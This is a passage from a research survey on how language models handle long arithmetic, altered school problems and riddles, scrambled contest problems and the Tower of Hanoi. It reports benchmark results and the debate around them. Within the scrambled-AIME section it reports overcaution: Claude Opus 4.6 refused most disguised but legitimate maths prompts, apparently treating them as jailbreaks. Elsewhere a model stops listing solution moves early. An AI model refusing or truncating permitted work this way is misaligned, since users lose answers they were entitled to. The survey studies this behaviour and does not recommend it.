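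### Is it fair to forbid written steps?

A test that asks for only the answer may measure the lack of room to write out the steps more than the lack of a method. Few people could add two 60-digit numbers if they had to write only the answer, starting from the left. Bie and colleagues reply that they tried several other prompts and none worked significantly better, and that an intelligent system shouldn't depend on how a clear request is worded. But they don't report how much hidden reasoning each model could do before it answered, and hidden reasoning makes a large difference on some calculations.

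Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models on numbers of up to 15 significant digits. The models did very well at addition whether or not they reasoned at length. Every model that reasoned little or not at all did very poorly at multiplication, and those results improved only when models could write many reasoning tokens. The harder calculations took between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens each. Multiplying two 15-digit numbers on paper takes 225 single-digit multiplications, so it is unsurprising that written steps help most there. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but couldn't rule out that the companies' systems did so anyway.

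More reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) tested Gemini 3 on 44 combinations of number task and format, of which addition was only a small part. On inputs longer than the usual range, high reasoning effort raised accuracy from 63.4% to 85.0% but used 21 times as many tokens. On inputs of ordinary length, it lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 86.4%.

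The objection is therefore partly right. Testing models without written steps can understate what they can do, especially in multiplication. The score is still informative about ordinary use, because a model adding a column of figures while writing a report may not reason about the sum at length.

### Results from late 2026

In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave newer models long sums and products to compute on 31 October 2026, with reasoning set to high and no tools. Each model had 20 problems of each size and could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem.

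| Model | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 20-digit products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The three commercial models at the top of the table also got every sum of 10 and 30 digits right, so they made no mistakes at the three lengths tried within the range that Bie and colleagues tested. Twenty sums per length is a small sample, and a model that fails one time in ten would get all twenty right about 12% of the time. Even so, the improvement is large. GPT-6.1 Sol made three errors in 40 sums of 300 or 1,000 digits, which together contain roughly 5,000 close carries. If all three errors were mistaken carries, the error rate would be about 0.06% per close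 carry.

Many of the other failures occurred because the model reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, which allows about 33 per column in a 1,000-digit sum. At that length, most of the open-weight models (those anyone can download) ran out of tokens before finishing, as did Gemini 4 Argon in eight of its eleven failures. Some of these answers might have been correct with a higher limit.

The errors of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are more troublesome for a user because the models finished well within the limit and gave wrong sums in the same form as right ones. These answers had between 1 and 637 incorrect digits. Mohsenvand didn't sort the errors by type, but a missed carry usually affects one or a few digits, while a slipped or dropped digit makes most of the digits that follow wrong.

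### Running code

Letting the model run a program avoids nearly all of these errors. A Python program adds whole numbers of any ordinary length exactly, so the model only has to copy both numbers into one line of code and copy the result out. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually did this when Bie and colleagues allowed it, and it was the only entrant whose accuracy didn't drop significantly with length. It still made occasional mistakes, either because it didn't run code or because it copied the result wrongly.

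Mohsenvand tried to get the same exactness from a network by limiting what it reads. A small model reads three cells of a written sum at a time, two digits and any carry, and outputs the result for that column. Ordinary software moves the model along and records its output. Only 242 different inputs can occur in addition, and 2,446 across all the operations covered, so all of them can be tested. The model got every one right, and a computer-checked proof shows that a model that does so will be right on numbers of any length, provided the surrounding software works as intended. The model solved all 220 problems in the comparison, including every 1,000-digit sum.

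The proof doesn't apply to a model that reasons in the usual way, where each step can depend on all the earlier ones. Mohsenvand also proved that no finite set of tests can guarantee that such a model will answer correctly at every length.

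## School problems and riddles with one detail changed

Language models can get a short question wrong if it closely resembles a famous one but has a different answer. Researchers have made small changes to school arithmetic problems and well-known riddles, on which models had been scoring very well. The strongest models now cope with most of the changes tried on mathematics problems. In a June 2026 study, leading models were right only about half the time on altered riddles, although they had to answer without reasoning at length.

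### GSM8K and the 2024 study

GSM8K, published in 2021, is a collection of more than 8,000 school word problems. They require only basic arithmetic, usually in a handful of steps. The 1,319 test questions became a standard measure of mathematical reasoning in language models. Because the questions are public, models may have been trained on them, which could explain part of a high score.

To find out how much the scores depended on the exact questions, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the test questions into templates. A template keeps the wording of a problem but has blanks for the names and numbers. A simple one in this style might read:

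> NAME picks X kiwis on Friday, Y on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. How many kiwis does NAME have?

The answer is always X + Y + 2X, so Omar has 75 if he picks 20 on Friday and 15 on Saturday, and Lena has 105 if she picks 32 and 9. Each template also had conditions on the numbers, for instance that a division must give a whole number. The team filled in every template 50 times, producing 50 versions of the same 100-question test.

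The 25 models tested ranged from small open-weight ones to GPT-4o and OpenAI's early reasoning models. Changing the names in a problem made little difference to accuracy, changing the numbers lowered it more, and adding clauses lowered it further. Each model's score also varied between versions of the test. The gap between the best and worst scores was over 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini.

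Luck could produce much of the variation in scores that Mirzadeh and colleagues treat as a sign of fragile reasoning. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting any given question right. Over 50 versions of a 100-question test, its best and worst scores would typically differ by about 18 points. The gap would be smaller if the model always solved some templates and never solved others, but a gap of 12 to 15 points is still weak evidence of fragile reasoning.

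For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range of scores on the altered ones, as would be expected if some of the originals had leaked into the training data. The difference was negligible for GPT-4o.

The largest drops came from adding an irrelevant remark. In one problem, the remark was that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, but models subtracted five, leaving Omar with 70 instead of 75. Remarks of this kind reduced accuracy by up to 65%, and GPT-4o's score fell from about 95% to 63%. Putting several solved examples of the same question in the prompt didn't fix this. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating solutions from their training data, which use nearly every number in the problem.

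When a model subtracts the small kiwis, the subtraction may reflect a plausible reading of the question. School problems seldom mention a number for no reason, so a reader might suspect that the small kiwis are meant to be thrown away. How much of the drop comes from bad reasoning therefore depends on how clearly irrelevant the added remarks were.

### The same problems in 2026

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered the same 100 problems in several ways. A language model wrote the altered versions, and automatic checks rejected about a fifth of them. One check was whether an added sentence was irrelevant. The scores below give more weight to versions whose text changed more.

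| What changed | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Wording | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Typing errors added | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Layout | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences added | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Background detail added | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
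| Conflicting instructions added | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

Only conflicting instructions had much effect on the two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Irrelevant sentences, which had sharply reduced scores in 2024, lowered o4-mini's score by less than two points. GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, still lost 21 points. Conflicting instructions are a different kind of test, because following them means doing something else, such as using the wrong operation or disregarding part of the task. The scoring counted ignoring them as correct, but a user who adds an instruction usually wants the model to follow it.

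None of these models was new when the study appeared in August 2026, so current models may do better. A more serious gap in the evidence is that all six kinds of change left the numbers in the problem, and therefore the answer, unchanged, so a model that had memorized the answers to GSM8K could have passed.

Two other studies did change the numbers. For *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) wrote software that works out the calculation behind a problem, replaces the numbers with new small ones and computes the new answer. On GSM8K, this lowered the accuracy of three open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (70B), Gemma4 (31B) and GPT-OSS (120B), by 12 to 26 percentage points. On two collections of shorter, more regular problems, accuracy mostly stayed near or above 98%.

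A drop of that size on primary-school arithmetic is surprising, and part of it may come from the method. The software made new versions only of problems that a model had already answered correctly. A model that is right 90% of the time would fall from 100% to about 90% on those problems even if they were unchanged, because only its first attempts were selected for success. The process was also largely automatic, so some altered problems may have wrong official answers, which would count against the model. Such mistakes are more likely in long problems. Barker and colleagues did filter the results for quality, so these doubts weaken the finding but don't invalidate it.

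*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), the other study, used one short problem. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has four sisters, the answer is five, because Alice is also his sister. Only the numbers changed between versions, and none was above seven. GPT-4 was almost always right with one pair of numbers and almost always wrong with another, over 60 attempts at each.

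Control questions showed that models could add one and count Alice as a girl, which ruled out the simplest explanations for their errors. When asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer as the original question, they were right whatever the numbers were. Reasoning models such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did clearly better on the original question and its variants, but their accuracy still varied widely with the numbers. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from almost no correct answers to a strong score after further training on problems of this kind, so a good result on such a puzzle today could mean that a developer has trained on it.

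Although both studies came out in 2026, neither included a leading commercial model from that year.

### Scrambled contest problems

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on harder problems, taken from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for talented secondary-school students. It disguised the text of the 2024 and 2025 problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words, mixing two problems together letter by letter, or writing the text into a grid along a winding path. In nearly every case the prompt explained how to undo the disguise, and the problem underneath was unchanged.

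| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were therefore largely able to recover the problem and then solve it, but an unfamiliar layout could still lower their scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran along the rows of the grid, turning back at the end of each row, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, dropped from 16% to about 1% with the same change.

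Claude Opus 4.6 looks as fragile as the small open-weight models, but this is because it refused most of the prompts with rearranged symbols, and the scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Golikov and colleagues attribute its drop to these refusals after reviewing the responses. They suspect that Claude's safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as a jailbreak, an attempt to get a forbidden request past the filters by disguising it. The 52% drop matters to a user who needs an answer, but it doesn't measure how well Claude does mathematics.

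For the open-weight models, the drops reflect both how well a model can decode the disguised problem and how well it can solve it. Letter-level disguises break up the usual tokens, so a model may never recover the original problem. Some of these models scored zero on the letter-by-letter mixture, but all the models did relatively well when the disguise only replaced or padded words. On one grid layout, Nemotron-7B solved none of the problems and wrote an average of 27,000 tokens. The limit was about 32,000, so some attempts probably reached it before finishing.

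### Riddles without the trick

To solve a riddle, the reader has to look past the obvious meaning. In one old example, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is the day after Sunday.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, made 30 pairs like this one. They collected real riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a plain reading was enough to answer it. In another pair, three girls stay dry with one umbrella because it isn't raining. In the altered version, it is raining and they have three umbrellas. The researchers asked each of nine models all 60 questions ten times, prompting for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation.

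The researchers also gave the questions to 100 adults at Princeton University. Each person answered three real riddles and three altered ones on paper, with no time limit.

| Who answered | Real riddles | Altered riddles | Real riddles recalled nearly word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
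| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| All models | 84.9% | 50.7% | |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% came from treating the riddle as a trick question. People tended to make the opposite mistake on real riddles, where 57.6% of their errors came from taking the riddle literally.

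Claude Opus 4.6 did best of all the models on real riddles but worst on the altered ones.

The comparison with people is fairer for the altered riddles than for the real ones. The team discarded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, while the models' training data almost certainly included many of the riddles. People who knew the originals would have scored higher on them. They might also have scored lower on the altered versions, but this experiment can't show whether that's true.

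The researchers tested what the models had memorized by giving each one the first 40% of the words of real riddles and asking for the exact continuation. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word. All nine models could finish a well-known riddle about an echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears.

Recalling a riddle helped models solve the original but made them less likely to solve the altered version. Fascendini and colleagues measured recall by how closely each model's continuation matched each riddle. For every standard deviation increase in similarity, the odds of solving the original riddle rose by 43% and the odds of solving the altered one fell by 24%. For a model with a 50% chance of solving an altered riddle, that would lower its chance to about 43%.

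This is good evidence that memory was part of the problem. If some riddles were simply easier than others, their altered versions would probably be easier too. But a strong memory doesn't make the mistake inevitable. Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still got 86.0% of the altered ones right, more than the average person and including some that Claude usually got wrong.

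According to Fascendini and colleagues, all of these scores come from models answering without reasoning mode. They turned that mode off themselves only for Qwen3.5, whose long responses kept timing out, and used each provider's default settings for the other models. Many people use these models with reasoning on, so the table doesn't measure how often they fail in everyday use.

### Does reasoning help?

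Two studies from 2025 give conflicting answers. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The researchers use "phantom recall" to mean confidently repeating a memorized solution that no longer fits. Models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles and did much worse on the altered ones, but in each pair of models from the same company, the one the researchers classed as "thinking" did better.

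| Company | Without extended thinking | With extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, 29.5% | o3, 59.7% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48.3% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 58.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46.3% | Claude Sonnet 4, 54.4% |

Each row compares two different models, so some or all of the improvement could come from differences between them. Claude Sonnet 4 is newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is more capable than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains were also uneven. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 puzzles that Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed, but missed 25 that the older model solved.

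Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* by testing several models with reasoning switched on and off. They used 80 altered puzzles and 84 altered mathematics problems, 34 of which came from the AIME.

| Model | Puzzles, reasoning off | Puzzles, reasoning on | AIME, reasoning off | AIME, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 50.7% | 46.7% |
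| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 43.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 42.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 52.2% | 46.1% |

Reasoning made three of these four models much worse at the puzzles and had no effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the AIME problems, the two Qwen models lost a lot of accuracy, while the differences for Claude and Gemini were within the margin of error.

Extra reasoning can make a model's answer worse, as one altered puzzle shows. In a famous problem about breeding rabbits, the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, where each number is the sum of the two before it). The altered version starts with a permanently infertile pair, so the number of pairs never changes. With reasoning off, a model answered correctly. With reasoning on, it produced the Fibonacci sequence, after reasoning that the plain reading was trivial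 and that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile.

Jang and colleagues use the term "reasoning rigidity" for cases where a model takes in the unusual condition and then overrides it. They found three recurring patterns: the reasoning goes through one reinterpretation after another, treats the question as containing a mistake, or uses only part of the instructions. In attempts that ended with a wrong answer, the reasoning moved closer to the original problem's solution as it went on.

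Making the model stop sooner reduces its errors on altered problems, but it also cuts short the long reasoning the model needs to solve many of the original ones. Cutting Qwen3-32B off after 2,000 tokens raised its accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 51.5%, but lowered its accuracy on the original AIME problems from 72.8% to 28.7%.

The two studies may differ partly because they changed different things. Reasoning helps when a change requires the model to work something out again, as in the problem about Alice's brother, where reasoning models did clearly better. It may hurt when a change makes the question suspiciously easy, because the extra reasoning can lead the model to answer a harder question instead. Jang and colleagues made their puzzles trivial on purpose. This explanation fits the results, but neither team tested it directly.

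The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. The newest models in any of these riddle and puzzle experiments are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, which Fascendini and colleagues tested without reasoning mode. These studies therefore do not show how often the models on sale in December 2026 make the mistake when they can reason at length.

### A trick question or a misprint?

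Arguably, the models' answers are sensible. Almost every text that starts like a famous riddle is that riddle, so a version with one word changed is more likely to be a misquotation than a deliberate trap. The question "How is this possible?" also implies that something is puzzling. If a friend asked it about a cowboy who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday, many people would assume the friend had told the riddle wrong.

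The objection is strongest when the altered text looks like a mistake. In one puzzle that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used, three ants sit at the corners of a triangle and all "randomly pick the clockwise direction". The question is how likely two of them are to collide. The official answer is zero, since ants going the same way never meet head-on. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all gave 3/4, the answer to the original puzzle, in which each ant picks a direction at random. But nobody can pick randomly from a single option, so the sentence is badly worded, and one model explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", which is a reasonable correction.

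Some official answers are also open to dispute. In another of these puzzles, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without getting any fur wet, and the official explanation is that the dog is bald. In the original, the river was frozen, and the marking rules counted that answer as wrong for the altered version even if it was plausible. Altering a puzzle without spoiling it is difficult. Jang and colleagues began with 450 altered AIME problems, and only 34 passed their checks for contradictions, unchanged answers and missing solutions.

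Other mistakes are harder to excuse. In a version of an old riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room with raging fires, a room of armed shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the original, the lions haven't eaten for three years, so they are dead. Models still chose the lions in the new version, on the grounds that they would be dead or harmless after three days. The official answer, that the fire is safe because it is in a fireplace, is debatable too. But the models' reason is false under any reading, because a lion can easily survive three days without food.

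It is also hard to excuse the models' answers to the cowboy riddle by saying the text looked like a misprint, since the altered version makes perfect sense. Fascendini and colleagues marked generously, accepting a horse named Sunday as long as the answer had the cowboy leaving on the day Monday. They also reject the defence that the models are making a rational bet on what is usual, because in their view a model that does this still hasn't checked whether this particular question needs a trick.

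Suspicion of a misprint seems to account for some of the failures, but a model still tended towards the familiar solution after being told there was no misprint. Jang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B three versions of a hint that the question had no typing errors and that the model should follow it as written. Accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, depending on the version. With reasoning off and no hint, the same model scored 43.4%.

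A model can cause trouble either by silently correcting a question or by silently taking it literally. The user may have mistyped and want a correction, or may be asking about an unusual contract or patient and need the details taken literally. The safest reply answers the question as written and mentions that it resembles a better-known one. The riddle experiment left little room for such a reply because its prompt required a single answer.

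Golsefid's study did give models credit for pointing out a flaw in a question. One set of questions consisted of GSM8K problems altered to have no valid answer. When essential information was missing, the four models pointed this out or declined to answer at least 92% of the time. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, the three commercial models did so only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise carried on with the arithmetic. The prompt's request for a final number may have discouraged objections, but the same request didn't prevent them when information was missing.

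## The Tower of Hanoi and other long procedures

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The stack starts on the first peg, with the largest disk at the bottom, and the goal is to move the whole stack to the third peg. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. As with long addition, one simple method works at every size, but the number of steps grows much faster.

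The usual method is recursive, meaning that it solves a large puzzle by solving smaller copies of it. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) describes it for n disks in three steps:

1. Move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the destination.
3. Move the n − 1 disks from the spare peg onto the largest disk.

The first and last steps are each a complete puzzle with one fewer disk. If M(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, and M(1) = 1. So M(n) = 2^n − 1, which is 255 for eight disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

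A solver can also choose each move without thinking about recursion. On every other move, the smallest disk goes to the next peg, always in the same direction and returning to the first peg after the third. On the moves in between, the solver makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. Each move is therefore easy to choose, and the difficulty is in making hundreds of them without a mistake.

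### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to test reasoning models. The team, at Apple, could make each puzzle longer without changing its rules, and software checked every move. These were the other three puzzles:

- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping along a row with one empty space. It takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
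- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The team mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its counterpart without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A solution didn't have to be the shortest, but a single illegal move made it wrong.

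On the smallest puzzles, models without reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was nearly perfect with five disks, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18% of the time and never solved the nine-disk one. On other puzzles, accuracy collapsed when the solutions were much shorter, at three pairs in River Crossing (11 moves) and four checkers of each colour in Checker Jumping (24 moves).

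The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, until about the point where accuracy collapsed. After that they wrote less, although most were far below their token limit. *RELIC* found the same pattern with long grammars. Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, but accuracy still collapsed at roughly the same puzzle sizes.

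Commentators disagreed about what this meant. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* took it as evidence that even the newest reasoning models don't reason reliably beyond their training distribution. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* replied that people who interpret such tests often overlook mundane explanations.

One mundane explanation is that errors compound. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of a perfect solution. The table shows what would happen if a model's accuracy per move stayed constant.

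| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 moves without an error, and at 99.9% it has an even chance of completing about 693. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a model with a constant error rate can seem to fail suddenly when two or three disks are added.

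A constant error rate doesn't fit all of Apple's results, though. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50, which suggests an error rate of roughly 1.5% per move. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle only about 63% of the time, but Claude solved it nearly every time. Accuracy per move must have been lower on the larger puzzles.

### Were the solutions too long to write?

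Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiment confused reasoning with the willingness to write a very long answer. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens can hold the full list of moves for about 12 disks. In an outside replication, one model stopped listing moves and wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

The limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, since 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks and answered that the models made their first errors early. With ten disks, for example, the first wrong move usually came within the first 100 of 1,023 moves. A model that had only stopped early would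 have left a correct but unfinished list.

Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, offered a variant that would account for the falling token counts as well as the early errors. On a ten-disk puzzle, DeepSeek-R1 soon wrote in its reasoning that "generating all those moves manually is impossible" and began looking for a shortcut. Goedecke, who had seen only DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, concluded that large puzzles test whether a model can invent a shortcut, while small ones test whether it can work through the moves.

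To test whether models fail because the solution is long, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position in each prompt and asked for only the next few moves. The model made ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks and still began to fail at around eight. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks on, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rule or getting closer to the goal.

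Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 make one move at a time through a tool. The tool blocked illegal moves and showed the new position after each legal one, so the models did not have to keep track of the disks. Their accuracy collapsed at smaller puzzle sizes than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and failed runs tended to go in loops. The study made only one run per setting, so the exact sizes are unreliable. Together, though, the two experiments are good evidence that the length of the answers was not the only problem.

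Critics also blamed chance, since a long answer gives a model many opportunities to pick an unlucky token. Shojaee and colleagues therefore ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, a setting in which it always picks the most probable token. Its accuracy collapsed slightly earlier, at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out unlucky picks as the main cause, but not compounding error, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

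### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen's most damaging objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. With a boat that holds three people, no more than five pairs can cross. The original experiment included larger groups with the same boat and counted every attempt at those puzzles as a failure.

The later version of *The Illusion of Thinking* covers only puzzles with up to five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues argue that their conclusion still holds, since most models had already failed at three pairs. But when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with those using a two-person boat, which can be solved for at most three pairs. So only some of that year's reasoning models failed this early.

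Gemini 2.5 Pro also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The solution is long but simple. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the other 99 across, one pair per trip, repeating the same two crossings for a total of 197. The hardest puzzles were those with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty for this puzzle.

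The same problem affects Shojaee and colleagues' comparison of puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. They suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models have seen few examples. Lawsen explains the gap differently, arguing that each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require a search. Shojaee and colleagues reply that an 11-move crossing has far fewer possibilities to search than a 255-move tower. That reply is weak, because someone who knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi doesn't need to search. Both explanations could be true, and outsiders can't check the training data.

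### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked several models to write a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct program in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen admits there were too few trials for firm statistics.

This shows that the models could express the method, but not that they had worked it out, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the models had probably seen many solutions. Shojaee and colleagues make this point and compare the use of tools to a student using software in an exam on integration. The program is the better answer for someone who just wants the moves, but the written-out list of moves is more useful for predicting how a model will handle a long job that no short program can do.

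The models' familiarity with the method may also explain why the supplied algorithm didn't help with the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues point out that an algorithm didn't help with Checker Jumping either, though that puzzle is less familiar. But the algorithm they supplied for it was a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends. Following such a search can take many more steps than writing down the solution, so the result doesn't clearly show whether a model can follow instructions.

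### Knowing the plan and carrying it out

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* separates planning from execution with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, it gets a word, looks up the word's number and adds that number to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

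Nearly all the models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the small open-weight models, had less than a 50% chance of still being error-free by turn 15. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the task requires no extra knowledge. The error rate also rose as the conversation went on.

That rise might have come from the growing length of the conversation alone, or from the models' earlier mistakes leading to more. The researchers tested this by rewriting the record of the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measuring accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models became less accurate even when the record contained no mistakes, so length mattered. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly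 perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but still got worse when it did.

The researchers call this self-conditioning. We would expect it from a system trained to continue the patterns in a text, since a record full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. People, by contrast, usually get better at a repetitive task with practice.

Reasoning mode removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong, because they worked out each turn without referring back to their previous answers. Reinforcement learning may also have helped, since it rewards correct results instead of likely continuations. Telling models to check their earlier totals worked less well, because they made mistakes in the checking too. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped, but this only works if the model doesn't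 need the older ones.

In a separate test, models received many words at once and had to return a single total. The researchers measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column of the table gives the error rate that would produce this result if errors were independent.

| Model | Longest list | Implied error rate per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 0.01% |
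| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 0.19% |

Without written steps, even very large models couldn't handle more than six words. These figures are for adding numbers, which can be done in any order, so they don't apply directly to a puzzle where each move depends on the last.

Self-conditioning could explain why Su and colleagues' models did so badly when playing one move at a time. The models saw all their earlier moves, including any pointless ones, and tended to repeat them. The word-adding study also looked for the effect in published records of failed agent runs. It found signs of something similar in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general research questions, 33% on a shopping task and 48% on household tasks described in text. These estimates are rough because whether a step in such a task was a mistake is often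 a matter of opinion.

### A million moves without an error

If a model's own history causes errors, one remedy is to remove it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi by making a fresh call for every move to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning mode. Each call contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, which software passed to the next call.

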